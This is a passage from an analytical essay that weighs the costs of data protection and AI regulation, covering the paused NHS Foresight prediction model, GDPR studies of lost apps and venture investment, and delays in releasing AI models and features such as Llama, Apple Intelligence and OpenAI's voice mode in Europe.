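Nobody outside the project knows how accurate the national model is. Ellershaw's slides list plans to predict about 1,500 diseases over 2023 and in the 30 days after a Covid infection, compare the model with a simple statistical method, and check its accuracy by age, sex and ethnicity. According to the preprint, as medConfidential quotes it, the researchers had run initial tests by the time of the pause but had not yet asked NHS England to check and release the results. This is the most definite loss from the pause, because the answer to a useful scientific question is in a system that the researchers can't enter. NHS England could recover much of it by checking and releasing the summary figures, without restarting the project.

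*Foresight* (2022) reports results for an earlier version of the model, tested on the records of two London NHS trusts and an American hospital. The medical event that came next was among the model's ten most likely predictions about 80 percent of the time in London and 91 percent in the American data. Five clinicians also reviewed forecasts for 34 invented patients and judged 97 percent of the top predictions relevant. These are good results, but many next events are easy to predict. For example, someone with diabetes will probably have another entry related to diabetes. A doctor needs warning of an illness that isn't obvious yet, and the warning has to be better than what existing tools provide. English GPs already use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and decide whether to offer statins.

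Even without the pause, the model could not have been used in clinics under its existing permission. According to the slides, the model and its predictions had to stay inside the secure system and could be used only for Covid-related research. Its data ended in December 2023, so it lacked the last year or two of a patient's history. Before doctors could use it, the researchers would have needed a new permission, a live connection to records, trials in real clinics and approval as a medical device. They were very unlikely to finish all that by the end of 2026, so the pause has probably not yet harmed any patient. Any loss would come later, if the pause delays a useful model.

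A prediction also helps only if somebody acts on it and the action works. Peter Bannister, of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, said in comments for the Science Media Centre that "improved prediction alone will not drive better health". A randomized trial in south Wales supports his point. In the trial, 32 general practices began using software that scored each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission, so that staff could help the people most at risk. Emergency admissions rose by about 1 percent, and costs also rose.

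An example with invented numbers shows how much these links matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Foresight predicts better than existing tools, a 20 percent chance that the NHS would then adopt it, and a 30 percent chance that adopting it would improve health. Success would save 1,000 lives a year, and other models would provide half of that benefit. The expected loss from a pause of a year and a half is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 1,000 × 0.5, or about 22 lives. Someone who takes the launch announcement at face value would set all three chances to 1 and get 750.

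### Similar models on other data

The half in that example stands for substitution, and other groups did publish similar models while Foresight was paused. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Delphi-2M predicts more than 1,000 diseases about as well as existing tools predict single ones. The researchers also tested it, unchanged, on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. Given one person who later developed a disease and one who did not, it ranked the first as the higher risk about 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 76 percent in the British data and 50 percent for guessing.

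In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a generative model on 7.6 billion events from the GP records of 23 million UK patients, close to the roughly 8 billion events in Ellershaw's slides. Their work is the strongest evidence that British data rules did not forbid this kind of research. In the United States, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) used the records of 118 million patients and found that models improved with more data and computing power.

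That finding supports the main argument for Foresight, that records for a whole country would allow better predictions. UK Biobank volunteers were between 40 and 69 when they joined and tend to be healthier than average, so Delphi-2M had little data on children or rare diseases. Foresight would have covered both. However, Richard Dobson, one of its lead researchers, called its data "broad but shallow" because it lacked doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. The other models probably replace most of what Foresight would have offered a middle-aged person worried about a common disease, but much less of what it would have offered someone with a rare one.

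A net estimate also has to count what the rule protects. Removing names does not make records anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children, whose dates of birth are almost certainly unique to her and are linked to everything else in her record. No one has reported a leak from Foresight, and the secure system makes one less likely.

The larger risk is that patients stop trusting the NHS with their data. In 2021 the government planned to collect GP records for general research. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the plan collapsed. People who opt out after a broken promise are missing from later studies too. The RCGP made this argument in 2025, and it is consistent with the finding from American health information exchanges that consent rules can help data sharing.

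### What researchers' testimony can show

Miller and Tucker could study American privacy laws by comparing states, but a national rule usually applies to everyone at once. So evidence about such rules tends to come from researchers describing what happened to their own work, as Sudlow did.

Ireland is a stronger example. Its Health Research Regulations of August 2018 required researchers to get a patient's explicit consent before using personal data, unless a committee declared that the public interest in the research significantly outweighed the need for consent. Many intensive care patients are unconscious, and their relatives generally could not consent for them. The committee did not start work until 2019. One intensive care group said its research stopped for almost a year.

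Reports like this are good evidence for the first link in the causal chain. The group knew when and why it stopped enrolling patients, and anyone could check the dates against its records. The explanation also makes sense, because a rule that requires consent restricts research most when patients can't speak. The government later accepted part of the criticism, and since 2021 researchers in emergencies have been able to enrol patients before asking for consent, under certain conditions.

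But the group's report does not show how common the problem was or what patients lost. Researchers whose work continued had little reason to write about it, so published complaints will overstate the average effect. Many intensive care trials run in several countries, and a pause in one country only slows the trial. Suppose a trial needs 2,000 patients and enrols 1,000 a year, 100 of them in Ireland. If Ireland drops out for a year, the trial finishes about five weeks late. A study run only in Ireland would be delayed by the full year. Irish patients might also lose more than those five weeks if hospitals that take part in trials give better care, but the testimony can't establish that either.

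Researchers' testimony is also a poor guide to which rule caused a delay. They often blame the GDPR, which has also held up launches of AI models in Europe, but it does not require consent for health research. It lets each country choose its own safeguards, and Ireland chose consent. British hospitals were subject to the GDPR in 2020 when they ran the RECOVERY trial, which showed within months that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives among severely ill Covid patients. The Irish group's lost year is evidence about the Irish regulations and the committee's late start, not about the GDPR in general.

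The GDPR does obstruct some research. After it took effect, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health for a long-running study of the genetics of type 2 diabetes, because the American agency could not give the guarantees the institute thought the law required. Vukovic and colleagues (2022), in *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe*, found that the GDPR helps researchers reuse health data by giving countries a common set of terms and by treating research as a compatible reason to reuse data collected for another purpose, as long as there are safeguards. They also found that it hinders reuse because countries, and even hospitals in the same country, interpret it differently, and a cautious data protection officer can refuse what another would allow.

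Those differences would allow a better test. Trial registries record when studies start and how many patients they enrol, so someone could compare the change after 2018 in Ireland with the change in countries that applied the GDPR without a similar consent rule, to see whether the intensive care group's experience was typical.

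## European data protection law and apps that were never made

When Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to America, everyone involved knew which study it was holding up. A larger claim is that the GDPR prevented products nobody can name, by making some apps too costly or risky to write and some start-ups too costly or risky to fund.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Under the law, a firm needs a legal ground, often the user's consent, to process personal data. It has to let people see, correct and delete the data it holds on them, and regulators can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The law covers any firm in the world that handles the data of people in the EU.

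Opponents of AI rules cite the GDPR's effects as evidence of what AI rules will do. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, lists fewer app launches and fewer venture capital deals among the GDPR's results and predicts that the EU's AI Act will be more complex still. The Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote in *Regulating AI* that Europe's more extensive AI rules had slowed progress there, and cited a study of venture capital as evidence. That study is about the GDPR, and its data end five years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

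### Counting the missing apps

The best-known evidence comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Google publishes no list of Play Store apps, so the researchers built one. They started with a partial list, looked up each app, added the "similar apps" that the store suggested, and repeated this until the only new suggestions were newly released apps. Every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, they recorded which apps were still in the store and how many installations and user ratings each had. The data cover 4.1 million apps.

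The store grew from 2.1 million apps in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then lost almost a million, or 32 percent, in a year. About 100,000 apps left each quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 left in the quarter it took effect.

New apps were harder to count because Janßen and colleagues found only 44 percent of them in the quarter they launched. Launches would therefore seem to fall at the end of the data even if nothing had changed. To avoid this, they compared the number of apps found within the same time after launch, for example within two quarters for apps launched in 2017 and in late 2018. On this measure, launches fell by 47.2 percent after the law took effect.

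Janßen and colleagues could not find a comparison group that the GDPR did not affect, so their estimate is a before-and-after comparison. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure was between 37.7 and 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected the whole world, but the same numbers would appear if something other than the law had removed the apps.

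Within one quarter, 29.7 percent of apps that asked for sensitive access, such as to a phone's location or contacts, had left, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps. The apps that left had also received fewer updates than those that stayed. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

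### The law or Google's clean-up?

In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), privacy researchers argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had let old apps accumulate for ten years. From 2017 it improved its automated review, which catches clones of popular apps, and announced action against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. In December 2017 it announced minimum technical standards, and according to the reply it then removed apps that nobody had updated. Apple's store, which was also available to European users, had no similar drop.

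The traits of the departing apps fit this explanation as well as they fit the GDPR, since a purge of neglected and intrusive apps would also remove those with few updates and many permissions. The timing fits a purge better. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, which looks more like one company's decision than that of thousands of developers. About half a million more had gone by the end of April. Janßen and colleagues' theory predicts that existing apps leave when the law takes effect and not before, because until then they keep earning money at no extra cost.

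Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so Apple's store had fewer abandoned apps for either cause to remove. But the GDPR clearly did not cause all of the exits, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, overstated the law's effect when it said the GDPR had forced out more than a third of apps (ITIF 2022).

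The loss of existing apps also mattered little to users, because those apps had only about 3 percent of all usage. The fall in launches matters more, and there is better evidence that the GDPR caused it. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. However, both stores were about ten years old, and developers may have been running out of room for new apps. On Google's store, launches fell from about 200,000 a quarter before the law to 100,000 after it and about 60,000 in 2020. A single rise in costs would more likely cause one drop than a continuing decline.

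### What is an unmade app worth?

If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the loss from fewer launches would be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers plan 100 apps, of which 5 would be hits and 95 would be duds, and that the GDPR makes 47 not worth launching. If developers can tell which are which, they will drop 47 duds, and users will lose almost nothing. If nobody can tell, the dropped apps will include, on average, 47 percent of the hits.

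If nobody can foresee which apps will succeed, usage of each new generation of apps should fall by the same percentage as launches, and if developers can foresee it well, usage should fall much less. Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by 47.2 percent and the new generations' usage by 45.3 percent, and inferred that success was close to unpredictable. But the match depends on how they measured usage. They counted new ratings and divided by the growing number of Android users. Without that division, usage fell by 32.4 percent, which suggests that developers had some foresight, as does the 40 percent fall in the number of apps that reached 100,000 installations.

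Peltzman had tried to answer the same question about drugs by looking at prescriptions. Janßen and colleagues went further by modeling how people choose apps, using the data to estimate how readily people switch between them. They then took the store as it was in the second quarter of 2017, removed 47.2 percent of the apps at random, and calculated the remaining consumer surplus. They repeated this 500 times and found that consumer surplus fell on average from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter, or 32 percent.

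That figure applies to a distant future in which every app on sale was released after the law. The average app in the data was about a year and a half old, but one in ten was nearly four years old or more. The dollar amounts are also much less certain than the percentage. Most apps are free, so their value to users has to be estimated from how people respond to the prices of the few paid ones, and Janßen and colleagues did not trust their estimate of that response.

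The percentage in turn depends on foresight and substitution. The table applies their figure of $28.74 per user per year to their alternative assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus | Loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight, estimated substitution | 32% | $29 |
| Slight foresight (a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality) | 17.5% | $16 |
| No foresight, but apps are much closer substitutes | 13% | $12 |

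Even a weak ability to predict which apps will succeed, a correlation of 0.12, cuts the estimated loss nearly in half, to 17.5 percent. That correlation also best reproduces the smaller fall in successful apps, so 17.5 percent is a better reading of the evidence than the 32 percent that ITIF and others repeat.

Janßen and colleagues also estimated what users gained in privacy. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 afterwards. Other studies had valued each permission avoided at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year, and a typical user has 45 apps, so the gain is between $1 and $11 per user. The top of that range nearly cancels the smallest loss in the table. The estimate leaves out other possible gains, such as less tracking on websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers under the law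 with others and finds that the law reduced the number of trackers, and that the reduction grew over time. Nobody has put a convincing dollar value on that reduction. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that researchers had done little to measure whether the law achieves its stated aims.

There may also have been too many apps before the law. Developing an app costs money, and a new one may mostly take users from similar apps. Janßen and colleagues calculated that if apps were worth less to users than 28 percent of the researchers' dollar estimate, the last apps to enter the store cost more to make than the value they added, so losing some of them was a gain. They were "hesitant to draw policy conclusions" about the GDPR from their results alone, but others who quote the figures rarely mention this.

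### The missing venture capital

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) examines an earlier stage, when investors decide which start-ups to fund. It uses difference-in-differences to compare deals in the EU with deals in the United States, at first with only about four months of data from after the law took effect. Relative to American deals, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The Colorado forecast used matching figures to predict job losses from a different law in the United States.

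The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019 and reports a relative fall in monthly deals of 26.1 percent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Several findings point to the GDPR as a cause. The fall was larger for new firms, firms selling to consumers, and start-ups that depended heavily on data (about 31 percent). European and American deals had followed similar trends before 2016. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that the gap came from a purely American event that raised US investment, such as the corporate tax cut of January 2018.

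The size of the effect is less certain, because money that leaves Europe may go to the American start-ups used for comparison. If each side has 100 deals and investors move 10 from Europe to America, Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals, but comparing its 90 with America's 110 suggests a fall of 18 percent. The comparison could also understate the effect, because American start-ups with European customers have to obey the GDPR too.

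The closest thing to a re-analysis is a later paper by much the same team. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated American from European investors. EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to US deals. Those led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. US investors also joined more deals led by European investors, so European founders recovered part of the loss.

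*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version, uses a stricter test. It measures the gap in investment between industries that rely heavily on personal data and those that don't, then compares how that gap changed in Europe and in America. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a slowing economy. Funding rounds with US investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2 percent in the European industries that rely heavily on personal data. This is the best evidence that the law itself changed investors' behavior, but it covers one type of deal and doesn't show that total funding fell by as much.

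The effect looks much smaller in dollars than in percentages. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) reports that American investment in the EU fell by about $1.6 billion a year, and that the drop eased over time. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. In the EU's economy of roughly $16 trillion, that gap is about $80 billion a year, so the fall in American investment explains about 2 percent of it. If European investors had cut their investment by the same amount, the share would be 4 percent.

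Some money also moved to start-ups working on privacy and data security. Investment in these European start-ups rose by 50 percent after the law, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals.

ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) presents the published figure as the fall in venture investment since the law. Jia and colleagues found a 26 percent fall in the number of deals, not in the amount invested, and their data cover less than a year after the law took effect.

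### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, named regulatory burden as one of the main causes of the EU's lag behind the United States. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, estimates that regulation accounts for about 2 percent of the lag in research intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of GDP. The venture capital figure above measures something else, so the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence.

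One study used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how research intensity varies with six factors, then multiplied each relationship by the difference in that factor between the EU and the United States. To take an invented example, if research spending rose by 0.04 percent of GDP for each extra percentage point of high-tech industry in the economy, and the United States had 10 points more, industry mix would explain 0.4 points of the gap.

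| Factor | Share of the EU–US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry mix | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Regulation | 1.7% (range −4.0 to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to 155 percent because the factors overlap, so they aren't parts of a whole. The more serious weakness is the measure of regulation, an index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The index scores rules that limit competition, such as barriers to starting a business, and barely covers data protection. A country could adopt the GDPR and keep almost the same score. The calculation also holds venture capital constant, so if the GDPR reduced venture capital, as Jia and colleagues found, that part of its effect isn't counted under regulation.

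Tomić and Dragičević also counted European patent applications before and after three EU policies. After the GDPR, applications in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6 percent in the EU and 47.4 percent in the United States. When they kept only "high quality" patents, growth was 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States. But their filter selects patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which favors the EU because a team from Germany, France and the Netherlands qualifies while one from Texas, California and New York does not. And since the GDPR increases demand for security technology, these patents are poor evidence about the apps it might have prevented.

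Another of their tests slightly favors the critics. They built a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of the United States and Japan that matched the EU's record before 2018. After 2018, the real EU fell 4.6 percentage points behind the synthetic one in privacy technology. The same test on countries without the GDPR often produced gaps as large, so the result could easily be due to chance. For the AI Act, they had one year of patent data from after the Commission proposed it in 2021 and none from after its adoption in 2024. Their claim to have refuted the idea that these laws suppress innovation is too strong.

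Their most useful evidence is the trend in the research intensity gap, which was already 0.82 points of GDP in 2005 and widened gradually to 1.40 points in 2023, without speeding up when any of the three policies arrived. More than half of the 2023 gap therefore existed at least 13 years before the GDPR began to apply, though a steady trend doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Comparing the two economies as wholes would be weak evidence even without that history, because there are only two of them and they differ in many ways at once. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture capital funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. Furman himself puts America's capital markets and immigration ahead of regulation as reasons for its lead. America's largest technology firms also have to comply with the GDPR for their European users, and they have still pulled ahead. But they were able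 to grow large first in a home market with looser rules, so the comparison may reflect the order in which firms meet regulation more than the rules themselves.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen consider the evidence on the GDPR mixed. They cite a paper covering 61 countries, which found that firms with heavy exposure to EU markets lost about 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Other research found that some firms shifted from radically new products to small improvements. However, some privacy rules slightly increased consumers' trust.

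### What carries over to AI

The GDPR studies support a limited forecast about AI rules. Fixed compliance costs will probably burden small and new firms most, and foreign investors will be most cautious while it is unclear how regulators will apply the rules. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, warned against generalizing further because each jurisdiction writes and enforces its rules differently. California's privacy law, for instance, lets firms collect data unless the customer objects.

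The lost apps argument fits products built on AI models better than it fits the models themselves, because thousands of small firms make such products and nobody knows which will succeed. AI also makes software cheaper to write, so a fixed legal cost becomes a larger share of the total. If an app costs $50,000 to build and $5,000 to make compliant, the law adds 10 percent. If AI cuts the building cost to $5,000, the same law doubles the total. Even so, the total would fall from $55,000 to $10,000, and far more apps would probably appear than before.

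Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they usually launch them somewhere, so researchers can list the ones that reached Europe late or never and don't have to estimate how many are missing. They can't use the GDPR studies to estimate how much such a model is worth to Europeans, because the data in those studies end in 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and cover phone apps that mostly make money from advertising.

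## AI models released late or not at all in Europe

Anyone can look up which AI models were released later in Europe than in the United States and which were never released in Europe, but outsiders can't see why the companies delayed or withheld them.

People who blame European rules usually offer a list of products. A January 2025 article in Fortune (2025) called Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the latest "casualty" of European rules, and also listed Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Sora reached Europe about five weeks later. Markeviciute (2025) gave a longer list with dates in *Consumer waiting game* and wrote that American products typically arrive three to five months late. The table uses those dates, except for Meta's assistant, whose dates come from *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools* (Kroet, 2025).

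| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app (Anthropic) | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | Spring 2025 | About 18 months |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | May 2024 | March 2025, in eight countries | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | 5 months |
| Sora (OpenAI) | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

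Lists like this leave out everything that arrived on time, so they can't show how common delays are.

### A count of 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, covers models that arrived on time as well as those that came late or never. It compares the availability in the United States, the EU and the UK of 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, 11 percent of the releases came late or never to the EU, and 7 percent came late or never to the UK.

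Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, so the other three companies together must have been below 11 percent in the EU.

These percentages give a short delay to a minor model the same weight as the absence of a major one. The researchers therefore also checked whether Europeans ever lacked the best model of the day, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The UK never waited for a top-ranked model, and the EU waited only for Claude 3 Opus, which reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days later than in the US. Developers in the EU could build the model into their own products from the first day.

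The main regulatory barrier to releasing AI models in Europe was data protection law, particularly where it concerns training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, had caused delays. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

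Delays also became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. At the average pace over the eight years, the four companies would have released about 20 models in five months. If each still had an 11 percent chance of being late, the chance of seeing no delays by luck would be about 10 percent. Companies now release models faster than in 2018, so the actual number of releases was probably higher, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

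GovAI's researchers offer two reasons for the improvement. Regulators had explained how data protection rules apply to language models, and the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with legal departments and more interest in selling everywhere. The second reason matters when estimating the size of the lost benefit. If a company needed ten months to comply with European law because it had hardly any lawyers, either a lighter law or more lawyers would have shortened the wait.

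In early 2026, developers released some models only to selected organizations, in the United States as well as elsewhere, because of the models' abilities in areas such as hacking. The researchers think that American national security policy, including an export order that made Anthropic withdraw models, may now be a greater obstacle to Europeans' access than European regulation.

### How the researchers assigned causes

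The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 late or missing releases in their dataset. That total presumably counts a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. The researchers "tentatively" attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation, adding that it was not necessarily the only cause. They thought nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, a lack of support for European languages or a product that wasn't ready. The other three fall into neither group.

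The conclusion that regulation caused most of the delays would fail only if at least 22 of the 56 attributions were wrong. Careless errors are unlikely to add up to that many, but a shared bias could. Much of the public evidence about why a company held back a product comes from the company itself, and blaming regulators sounds better than saying the product isn't ready.

Comparing the EU with the UK is useful because it depends much less on what companies say. The UK kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, and has about 70 million people, compared with the EU's 448 million. A company considering only sales would prioritize the EU, yet more releases came late there than in the UK. The GovAI researchers attribute this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers about what the law requires. Language must explain part of the difference, because a product that works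 only in English can launch in Britain, but it was the main problem in at most nine of the 68 cases.

The comparison also suggests a more realistic counterfactual than having no data protection law. If EU regulators had applied the same law the way British regulators did, the EU would have had about 26 late or missing releases over eight years instead of 41, or about two fewer a year.

Some press coverage overstated the result. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported that the rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had left 11 percent of advanced releases delayed or blocked. The researchers counted launches, not adoption, and did not attribute every delay to regulation. If regulation caused the same share of delays in both markets, it held up about 9 percent of releases in the EU. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of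 frontier AI in Europe*, was more exact and mentioned the researchers' warning that enforcement of the AI Act could still create barriers. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design rules, and the data support little more than that.

### Meta's statement about Llama

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would soon release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, but would not offer it in the EU. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. The company blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's complaint concerned the GDPR, not the AI Act.

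In May 2024 Meta said it would train models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. In June it had to pause the training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later regulators from across the region sent it dozens of questions. Meta said it had briefed them months before and received little feedback.

The dispute explains why Meta stopped training on Europeans' posts, but it explains less well why Europeans could not use a model trained on other people's posts. A Meta representative told Axios that models need European data to reflect the region's terminology and culture. That would explain a worse product in Europe, but Meta offered none. The company also planned to release a larger text-only Llama in the EU, under the same law and during the same dispute. Perhaps its lawyers thought photographs riskier than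 text, since pictures of people are often personal data. This would fit GovAI's finding about images and audio. Even so, no regulator had forbidden the release, and Meta chose to stay out while it was unsure of the law.

Meta's plans for Britain fit that account. It intended to launch the model there, under a nearly identical law, because it saw less uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that firms hold back when they can't tell what the rules will be. Their argument applies well here, and it suggests quicker guidance as the remedy.

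The statement is weaker evidence because Meta gives Llama away, so withholding it cost the company almost nothing in sales. Meta also attributed the delay of its AI assistant to the Irish regulator's questions about training data. That delay was a greater loss, because it kept the assistant from hundreds of millions of people who already used WhatsApp and Instagram. A company is unlikely to accept that for 18 months just to protest regulation.

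In September 2024, Meta released a Llama model that could read images. Its license excluded people and companies based in the EU, but Europeans could use products that others had built with it. They could also download an image-reading model that the French company Mistral released the same month, so European law did not rule such models out. Meta still kept its next generation, Llama 4, out of Europe in April 2025, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025).

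### Apple, OpenAI and the reasons they gave

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed such delays, asked whether companies might have more strategic reasons for them, and found the connection between the DMA and Apple's delay unclear.

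The way Apple launched the features supports its explanation. From October 2024, people in the EU could use them on a Mac, though only with the language set to American English. The DMA's duties covered the software on iPhones and iPads but not on Macs. If the obstacle had been a shortage of servers or a worry about privacy law, Apple would probably have kept the features off Macs in the EU too.

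But the update that brought the features to EU iPhones in spring 2025 also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Without the DMA, someone in Lyon would have had the features five months earlier, but only in English. So for most Europeans, the law caused a delay much shorter than the five months in the table, and possibly none. Another withheld feature, which lets people control an iPhone from a Mac, was still missing from the EU in September 2025.

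Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called Apple's decision a "stunning open declaration" of anticompetitive behavior, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Her argument was that if a company will launch a feature only where it doesn't have to share access with rivals, it must value keeping them out. Both sides say the DMA led to the delay, but they disagree about whether the competition the law protects is worth the wait.

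OpenAI's delay is the weakest of the three cases. At the start of October 2024 it offered a new voice mode for ChatGPT in the UK but not in the EU. Press reports linked the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it is hard to see how it would apply to a consumer chatbot. On October 22 OpenAI announced that the feature was coming to the whole EU. The ban did not take effect until February 2025, and the rule had not changed when OpenAI released the feature. OpenAI's lawyers may have needed a few weeks to conclude that the ban didn't apply. In that case the law did cause the delay, but the loss was a few weeks of one feature.

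Companies may also delay products to put pressure on regulators, since customers annoyed by a missing product are useful to a company that wants looser rules. Meta and Google both wanted looser rules. In a submission on simplifying EU digital law, Meta (2025) wrote that Europe "can no longer afford to limit its potential". Google's president for Europe, Matt Brittin, complained of more than 100 EU laws on the digital economy since 2019. In February 2025 Meta said it was ready to take its grievances to the US president.

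This shows little more than a motive, because a company that really found the rules burdensome would lobby against them too. Meta said that Google and OpenAI, which faced the same rule, were already training on European data, and both were selling multimodal models in Europe when Meta withheld its own. The GDPR therefore didn't stop every company, but it may have been a higher barrier for Meta, whose training data came from its own social networks. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Kroet that people on Facebook don't expect a company to use their data in this way. A higher barrier would also explain why Meta had the highest rate of delays. Bargaining probably influenced how loudly companies complained, and perhaps the decision on Llama, where Meta lost so little by withholding the model. It doesn't explain delays to products that companies wanted to sell very well.

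### The consumer groups' reply

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, denies that consumers lose anything from these delays. Its spokesman Sébastien Pant told Kroet that if companies can't guarantee that their AI products respect the law, "then consumers are not missing out", because such products are not safe enough to release yet. He added that companies should adapt to the law, not the other way round.

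For the net estimate, BEUC's position means that the harm prevented is always at least as large as the benefit lost. This is reasonable when the unlawful part of a product is what harms its users, as with an assistant that leaks their messages. It is much less convincing when the dispute is about training. If Meta trains a model on Americans' posts and then withholds it from Europeans, nobody's privacy improves. BEUC also assumes that the withheld products were unlawful, but regulators had not ruled on the multimodal Llama, and Apple's features were legal on a Mac.

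A better way to judge the reply is to compare the released product with the one the company withheld. If the company had to change the product, the delay gave people some protection. X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok after the Irish regulator took the company to court, so people got both the chatbot and the protection. If the product arrived unchanged under the same law, as OpenAI's voice mode seems to have done, the delay protected no one.

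Euroconsumers, which represents people in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, was more cautious than BEUC. It asked the authorities for clear guidance so that consumers would not be "deprived from AI innovation", a request that makes sense only if late products are a loss. But its survey had found that one person in three was very concerned about the growth of AI, so some Europeans might prefer a slower and more careful launch.

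### What a late model costs

When Claude 3 Opus launched in March 2024, Europeans could not use it in Anthropic's app, but they could use ChatGPT, whose model had led the rankings until then. The loss to a European consumer was the difference between the best chatbot and the second best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million Europeans would have paid $20 a month for Claude and valued it at $30, a surplus of $10 a month each. If using ChatGPT instead gave them $7 of that surplus, each lost $3 a month. Over 71 days, or 2.3 months, the total loss is about $7 million, less than two cents for each person in the EU. Without counting the benefit from ChatGPT, it would be about $23 million. The estimate covers only the period when the missing model was the top-ranked one. Claude's app had been absent from the EU since July 2023, but for most of that time Europeans had access to a better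 model.

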